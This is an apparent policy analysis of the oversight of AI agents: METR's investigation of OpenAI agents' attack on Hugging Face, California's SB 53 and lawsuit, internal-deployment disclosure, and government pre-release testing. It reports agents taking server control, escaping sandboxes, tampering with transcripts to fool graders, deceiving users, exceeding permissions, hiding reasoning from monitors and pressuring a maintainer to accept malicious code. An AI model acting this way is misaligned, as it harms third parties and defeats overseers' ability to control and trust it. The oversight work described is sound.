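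The report's timeline supports his point. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator access to the package server. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused the server to fail, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July, and approved the restart of experiments on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages on the new server. The investigators had agreed not to answer the obvious question of whether OpenAI should have restarted so soon.

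In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written shortly after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026), who write for the Institute for Law & AI, listed what the public still needed to know. The investigation answered several of their questions about the models and the models' instructions. It did not assess how OpenAI detected the breach, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, how quickly it told those affected, or how it would resume testing safely. A regulator would need those answers before deciding whether OpenAI had been careless.

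The investigators' relationship with OpenAI may also have affected the wording. METR needs the cooperation of AI companies to do its work. In a footnote, the team says it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting, editing and redaction decisions. OpenAI gave feedback on the draft, and the team changed the emphasis and tone in places. The team stands by its conclusions. It deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers cannot tell which sentences are milder as a result.

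The report's answers to the seven agreed questions deserve considerable trust because the team tested its data and explained where its methods had failed. But because OpenAI had power over the scope, the report could be accurate and still leave out the company's own decisions. Other developers could copy this arrangement and choose narrower questions.

### What METR wants, and what air-accident investigators already have

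METR had published a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants companies to record every case in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. In May, METR had documented 44 such cases in a study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

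A full investigation would establish what happened and look for the causes. Investigators would ask whether particular training had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would work. To find out, they would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the test environments, and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data with AI classifiers to count earlier cases of the same behaviour.

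The most demanding step would be an ablation test, in which a developer retrains a model without some of its original training data and compares the results. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed orders from the message board. If a model trained without the cooperation exercises ignored such orders, the exercises would be a likely cause. The team at OpenAI could not run this test because its agreement excluded training.

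METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits the description of a narrower investigation fairly well. However, a company that has completed one may see little reason to pay for a full investigation.

One model with legal force is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents whether or not the airline or manufacturer agrees.

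| | METR's proposal | Investigation at OpenAI | US air-accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A request to companies | An agreement with OpenAI | Federal law |
| Who leads | Ideally independent researchers | Three outside researchers, alongside OpenAI's own inquiry | The safety board, with help from the companies involved |
| Scope | The incident, its causes in training and the planned remedy | Seven questions about 18 days | Whatever the board considers relevant |
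| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Power to inspect, copy and subpoena records |
| Reproducing events | Access to every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the main model | Power to examine and test aircraft and parts |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Interviews, with subpoenas if necessary |

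Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer usually take part in the safety board's investigations because they know the aircraft best, much as OpenAI's researchers helped METR understand the data. But the board decides what to examine and writes its own conclusions, and the companies cannot delete passages. Operators must also preserve wreckage and records until the board releases them. No comparable rule required OpenAI to keep its research model or the contents of the message board.

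Under international rules, air-accident investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The US safety board cannot impose fines, and claimants cannot use its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. These limits give pilots, mechanics and engineers less reason to stay silent. An AI company that opens its records to researchers has no such protection, and the published results may be quoted in court.

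An AI safety board would face some problems that an aviation board does not. Air accidents are hard to hide, but an AI company may be the only party that knows an incident took place. The board would also need expensive computing power and staff who could earn far more at the companies they investigate. Even so, Arnold and Llerena make a good case for giving some authority investigative powers, since officials often cannot know which details they need until after a serious event, and so no reporting form can ask for all of them in advance. They suggest that when a full report would interfere with repair work, a company could first send a simple notice and give a thorough account later.

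### What OpenAI had to report to California

In the state's view, OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. Deception was the only category of critical safety incident that might have applied, and Arnold and Llerena could not tell from the public facts whether it did.

When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's report provided some evidence a month later. At least 20% of the agents in its collection had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but in every case the team saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. California could argue that deceiving a developer's grader amounts to deceiving the developer. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is different from subverting safety controls. The category also requires that the episode demonstrate a materially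 increased catastrophic risk, which would be even harder to show because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

The evidence also arrived too late for SB 53's reporting deadline. If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, any report was due by 5 August. The state gave its view on 10 August, and METR's report appeared on 26 August. When a reporting duty depends on whether a model was being deceptive, the developer has 15 days to reach a difficult conclusion about its own model, and nobody checks it.

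The public has little way to find out what OpenAI told the state. Any incident report it filed would be confidential, as would its summaries of risk from internal use, which might have mentioned the message boards that agents had been using since May. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the emergency office told the site that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

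### The subpoena and the count of 80

The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to start investigating. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. The inquiry could therefore cover events that METR's agreement had excluded.

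According to California's later complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had made only 27 such incidents public by the time the state sued, or roughly a third if both figures are right.

Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". These are cases that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. An agent that reached a website it was supposed to avoid might count as much as one that stole data. The number also cannot be compared directly with the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI says it has warned, because one incident may affect several organisations.

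METR's team saw one incident in great detail but could not investigate whether it was part of a pattern, while the Attorney General's office learned that there had been many incidents but says it received few details about them. The office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies obstructing the inquiry and says it has briefed the office several times (Detrow and Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

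### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. It was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state relies on two bodies of law that are older and more general than SB 53. It alleges that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, and that misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. No court has ruled on either claim.

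Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News.

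METR's findings support part of this argument. They establish that agents had gained control of the package server before the attack, and that OpenAI investigated the server's failure and then restarted its experiments. They leave open what managers understood on 7 July and whether a careful company would have waited longer. OpenAI could argue that it had repaired the flaw it knew about and had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate. The state would need internal messages and testimony to prove otherwise.

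California also alleges that the problem continued after OpenAI strengthened its security. According to the complaint, an agent escaped its test environment during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the account is accurate, OpenAI had greatly improved its monitoring since June, when nobody noticed the Medicare intrusion for weeks, but had not set it up to stop a run automatically.

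OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports the company had published. If he meant METR's report, it is weak evidence on the state's main claim, because the report's terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards. He also said OpenAI had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes this, citing the Medicare intrusion.

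The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about as much as METR's team used in computing credits. A court might count misleading statements separately and reach a much higher figure, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

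The suit may also produce the evidence that neither SB 53 nor METR's agreement required OpenAI to provide. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. But discovery is slow, and judges often let companies keep trade secrets under seal. If the two sides settle before a trial, most of the documents may never become public.

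## Reporting on AI systems used only inside the company

Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. AI companies also use unreleased models for everyday work, such as writing code, running experiments and producing training data for the next model. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

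A regulator can learn a good deal about a released model without the developer's help, because the model has a launch date, customers complain about it, and academics test it. A model used only inside the company provides none of this evidence, and it may be riskier than the public version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Companies may also let a model edit their code or start training runs, which an ordinary customer's chatbot cannot do.

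### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. They found the same three gaps in all of them, to different degrees.

Legislation often leaves unclear when its rules start to apply to internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", so a company could describe months of daily use as testing. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Its ban on deploying models that break its rules would therefore never apply to a model used only inside the company.

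The EU's law has a broader scope, but its boundaries are untested. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption for scientific research does not extend to a company speeding up its own commercial development. But the code of practice requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when the developer places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly the company's general safety framework, plus a report if something goes seriously wrong.

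Internal systems can also change substantially between scheduled reports. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model's abilities could be very different, but the company decides whether any single change was large enough to disclose.

The third gap arises because a regulator normally has to establish that a law covers an activity before it can demand information and check compliance. To establish that a law covers an internal model, however, the regulator needs information it cannot yet demand, such as the model's training compute, its capabilities and what staff use it for. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, but its register lists companies, not their internal models. California has no register.

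For the best-known developers, the lack of a public list of covered models matters more than the lack of a list of covered companies. The public learned that most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were below SB 53's compute threshold only because Anthropic announced it.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power stations, where US government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug trials, where the regulator sees the plans in advance. In both industries a company needs permission before it starts, so the regulator knows where to look. None of the AI laws they examined requires permission to use a model internally.

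### Fifteen questions for developers

SB 53 largely lets developers decide what to include in an internal-use summary. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose 15 questions that every developer should answer. The questions apply to any model, publicly available or not, that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research, products or core infrastructure.

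| Subject | What the developer would disclose | What the public could see | What regulators or trusted assessors could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of internal computing they use; where their abilities differ from those of public models | Rounded or relative figures; the model's family, after a short delay | Exact computing figures; the model's family before release |
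| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | Broad types of task | The specific processes models work on, and their autonomy |
| Safety measures | Safeguards in place; how the developer has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | A general account | Details of monitoring systems and of weaknesses found |
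| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access | A general account | Which employees have access; details of audits |

The confidential version would go to independent evaluators or to regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office. For now, Charnock and colleagues let developers decide exactly which details to publish. They would require a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days.

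If a company will not answer everything, the paper suggests starting with four items: the behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The answers should be useful and carry little risk for the company. Only the share of reviewed changes could be recalculated from records, while a developer could answer the other three in careful prose that an outsider would struggle to test.

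The proposal's main limitation, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is that a report may be hard to verify without access to the models and systems it describes. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written statement can be used against them if it proves false. This deters developers only if contrary evidence emerges, which for an internal system usually requires a leak, an accident or an outsider with access.

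### METR's pilot at four companies

METR, the nonprofit whose researchers later investigated the Hugging Face attack, obtained that access in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how their staff used AI agents and what monitoring they had. METR published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.

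METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which pieces of their non-public evidence the public report disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report, according to METR's announcement, which Backlist reposted as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

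The evidence on ability came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information about real use. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting an opponent's moves. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

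The attack on Hugging Face came two months after METR published its warning, and it fits that description of motive fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so the attack was not quite a rogue deployment.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and only two from the four companies, which contributed them privately and anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The count therefore reflects which companies publish their failures more than whose agents behave worst. It also understates how often agents cheated in METR's tests, because METR found more than 100 dishonest solutions and listed only the most interesting.

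In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so the company could have caught every case by applying routine monitoring. OpenAI was not checking for such conduct when its agent entered the Medicare portal a few months later.

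METR could not rule out that companies had missed or withheld much worse incidents. OpenAI's later search of old transcripts covers the months of the pilot, so some of the incidents it found may already have happened when METR was asking for examples.

The summaries that SB 53 requires would not have produced these findings, because each covers one company, goes only to the state and relies on an assessment that the company designed. METR could apply its own tests to four companies' models and publish its conclusions about all of them. It also assessed the companies without waiting for a product launch, and argues that regular assessments of this kind would reveal more about misalignment than examining one model at release.

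The pilot was less useful for enforcement. An official who read about the two anonymous incidents would not know which company to question. Participation was also voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Under its voluntary safety policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and aims to get outside reviews of them, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR has reviewed parts of these reports, as well as two earlier reports on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. The company makes its case first, and the reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports it. The reviewer's access has varied a great deal.

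| METR's review | Subject | What Anthropic gave METR |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | Internal documents, and answers to written and spoken questions |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report, including five passages missing from the public version; a draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | An internal review of the report; some results of monitoring for faster AI research; the questions in a staff survey and details of how Anthropic followed it up |
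| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal version of the report |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | The private version of the report and extensive internal data |

The May review found a problem that readers of the public report would have struggled to see. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

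Five employees at first gave a higher answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five never answered the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. An official who received a one-line summary of the survey would have had no reason to doubt that summary.

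The August report shows how much an accurate summary can lose. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

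METR did that review as part of an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing, staff surveys, the volume of code produced, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on research that agents had done alone. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

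The estimate was about 1.7 based on benchmark scores and rose to 1.9 when METR included recent unreleased internal models, according to Mowshowitz. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, when at least two newer ones were already complete, so even a review with extensive access can be out of date when it is published.

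Anthropic gave this access in exchange for control over publication. It could remove passages from the May and October reviews or block their publication, though it did neither. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) changed only slightly in wording and method after the company commented. By contrast, METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a table of which kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

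### What a quarterly summary could contain

An SB 53 summary could draw on the same internal records as METR's work. It could name the models in internal use, describe their tasks, give the main results of the risk assessment and explain what has changed since the previous quarter. A few figures calculated the same way each time would make it easier for the state to compare quarters and ask for evidence.

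One such figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's August report put it at a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company would have to define the measure, because AI could write 90% of the lines while people still made most of the important decisions. To check the figure, a regulator could select several hundred changes at random from the code repository and compare each with the agents' logs. For the changes in the sample that affect model training, the regulator could also check how many a human expert had reviewed and how long each review took.

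Different measures can give very different results. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, whereas METR found that the models were improving only about twice as fast. A company could quote the higher figure to impress investors or the lower one to reassure a regulator.

A summary could also list the agents' permissions. The most important are probably access to model weights, the ability to change training code or start a training run, and internet access. Companies already use access-control software to decide what each account can do, so a regulator could ask for an export of the agents' settings and then watch an employee try a few forbidden actions from a test account. This would show whether those restrictions are enforced, but it would not reveal agents using a human employee's login.

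The third useful figure is monitoring coverage, the share of agent runs that a monitoring system examines. Suppose a developer reports coverage of 99%. Its records of computing use show 1,000,000 agent runs in the quarter, but the monitoring log contains only 940,000. The true coverage is 94%, and the 60,000 missing runs could be harmless tests or runs by the agents with the most powerful permissions. The summary should therefore give coverage separately for each level of permission.

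A regulator could check what share of runs were monitored by using a small random sample. If it chose 300 runs at random from the computing records and found every one in the monitoring log, it could be about 95% confident that at least 99% of all runs were logged. If only 99% were logged, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test works only if the list of runs is complete, so the list should come from records that the monitoring team does not control, such as computing bills. The test also shows only that runs were monitored, not that the monitoring would have detected a problem.

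The EU's AI Office could request some of these records for models that the AI Act covers. California could ask developers to attach the figures voluntarily, but lawmakers would have to amend SB 53 to let officials check them. Until then, METR will know far more about internal use at Anthropic than a state official who has only a summary, but it can't make the company change anything.

### Secrecy and security

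Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Charnock and colleagues also warn that news of a rival moving computing power to internal research could push other companies to do the same.

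These arguments count against publishing the information but not against giving it to a regulator. SB 53 already keeps the quarterly summaries confidential, and a state office does not compete with Anthropic. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena METR's full report. The redactions also suggest a workable division in which the public learns how fast research is accelerating and only officials learn why.

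Security is a harder objection, because every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) has disclosed security failures of its own. In March, one of its researchers ran agents on a personal server that was open to the internet behind a login page. A fault in software written with AI silently disabled the login, which let someone steal a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had no access to companies' sensitive data, and METR believes the attackers reached none of it during its security incidents, but some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle.

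Regulators and reviewers could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive records on the company's premises and taking away only their notes, but they would then depend on the company's computers and staff, as METR's team did at OpenAI. Details of safeguards need particular care because a criminal or a misaligned model could use them to look for weaknesses. Outside access can also improve security. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company could then fix.

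Like deadlines for reporting incidents, a duty to disclose could discourage companies from examining themselves closely. Confidentiality reduces this risk, but a regulator can still act on a damning summary. A duty to report specific figures would leave companies less room to avoid self-examination than SB 53's duty to summarise whatever assessment they have made. For example, a developer that stopped checking its agents' runs would have to report lower monitoring coverage.

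## Government testing of models before release

California officials receive only a summary of how a developer assessed its own internal models. A government that tests a model itself may find dangers that the developer missed. Britain gets access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies. The United States has a voluntary framework, but it has also used export controls to force a company to withdraw models. The EU can legally demand access.

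### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta let it test new models before release, and it shares its findings with them so they can strengthen their safeguards. AISI cannot approve or ban a model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

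AISI builds its own tests, so its results don't depend on what a developer chose to measure. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional research company, which took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders, and the models had none of their usual safeguards. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a test that a model solves at once cannot show the limit of its abilities. AISI plans to run further tests on other companies' models, which would allow a comparison that no developer could make, because developers have no access to their rivals' unreleased models.

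This testing depends on companies' goodwill, because AISI cannot compel them to hand over their models. A company that expected a bad result could hand over its model late or not at all. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

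### The American framework and export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the order could not lawfully have created one because it invoked no statute that would allow this.

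Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

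OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. According to the risk analysts RANE (2026), OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". By the end of the month, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the action against Anthropic was not a one-off.

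CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised its framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to delay a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". This is compatible with Just Security's legal point that the order itself compels nobody, because a company that remembers what happened to Anthropic still has a strong reason to cooperate.

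Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for acting arbitrarily and after release, while noting that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. A formal licensing law would at least have to state its criteria. There is also some doubt about who directs the experts. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI centre, were reporting informally to a White House office. Companies and foreign regulators would have more reason to trust a test result if they knew that no politician could influence it.

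The administration has since turned to private testers as well. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside evaluators but creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December.

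### The EU's right to demand access

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model to judge compliance when that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

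Of the three arrangements, the EU's is the clearest about what happens when a provider refuses. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider, and it can also require the provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

Legal powers have not guaranteed early access, however. In May 2026, three months before fines could begin, the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos. By July, AISI was testing Mythos 5 with some safeguards switched off, although it has no power to compel developers. AISI had spent years building relationships with developers and a staff who could run such tests, and the Commission cannot get either by issuing a formal demand.

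Another weakness is that the AI Act sets no testing period before release and does not make release conditional on a test, so an evaluation might not begin until customers already have the model. A company could also keep a model off the EU market and argue that the Commission had no right to examine it.

### What each level of access can establish

Suppose a developer's release report states that a new model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. How thoroughly a government can check this claim depends on what the developer lets government testers do.

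| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can learn about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Use the model as a customer would | Whether the public version attempts the attack or refuses |
| Safeguards off | Run the model without the filters that block dangerous requests | Whether the model can carry out the attack when nothing stops it |
| Written reasoning | Read the text the model writes while it works | Why an attempt failed, and whether the model mentioned a test |
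| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether a little training brings out a hidden ability or removes refusals |
| Weights | Examine and alter the model's internal calculations | Whether its internal activity fits its stated reasons |

Testers who can only query a model cannot tell from a refusal whether the model is unable to carry out an attack or its safeguards are working. The difference matters if someone later steals the model or finds a way around the safeguards. Testing the model with its safeguards switched off resolves much of this uncertainty, and developers let AISI do this as a trusted partner.

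Even without safeguards, a model's failure to carry out an attack is hard to interpret. The tester may have given poor instructions, or the model may have held back. The model's written reasoning often helps, for example by showing that it found the right approach but ran out of time. However, this reasoning may omit part of what influenced the model. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report.

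Fine-tuning gives a stronger check. If a model always fails a task but usually succeeds after training on a few hundred worked examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Testers can also use fine-tuning to find out how much work a criminal would need to do to remove the model's refusals, which is important for any model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

Access to the weights allows the most thorough tests. Researchers can look for internal activity that appears when the model encounters a test, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves differently. A government that runs the model on its own computers can also keep its test questions secret from the developer, which might otherwise train the next model on them. The developer could instead run the government's analysis itself to keep the weights in-house, but then it might see the questions.

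Article 92 is broad enough to support requests for most of these forms of access, although a company might contest a demand for the weights. In Britain, the developer decides what access to give. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI now offers some private assessors source code, training data and saved versions of a model from different stages of training, which is more than a government tester usually needs for a single model. The policy institute IAPS recommends standard terms of access for outside evaluators in *Evaluation Awareness*. Standard terms would make results easier to compare, since a test run with a model's safeguards on is not the same as one run with them off.

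### AISI's own incident in July 2026

Tests without safeguards can endanger people outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AISI ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

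AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents the connection, so they did not have to break out of a sealed environment the way OpenAI's agents had earlier that month. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

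AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. According to Cyber Daily, AISI published an account on 4 August. It also published a 35-page technical report, according to Out-Law. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the software project. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted.

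AISI went from discovery to publication in seven days, while OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare intrusion to email the affected agency. AISI also admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Because AISI had investigated itself, it planned an independent review by METR.

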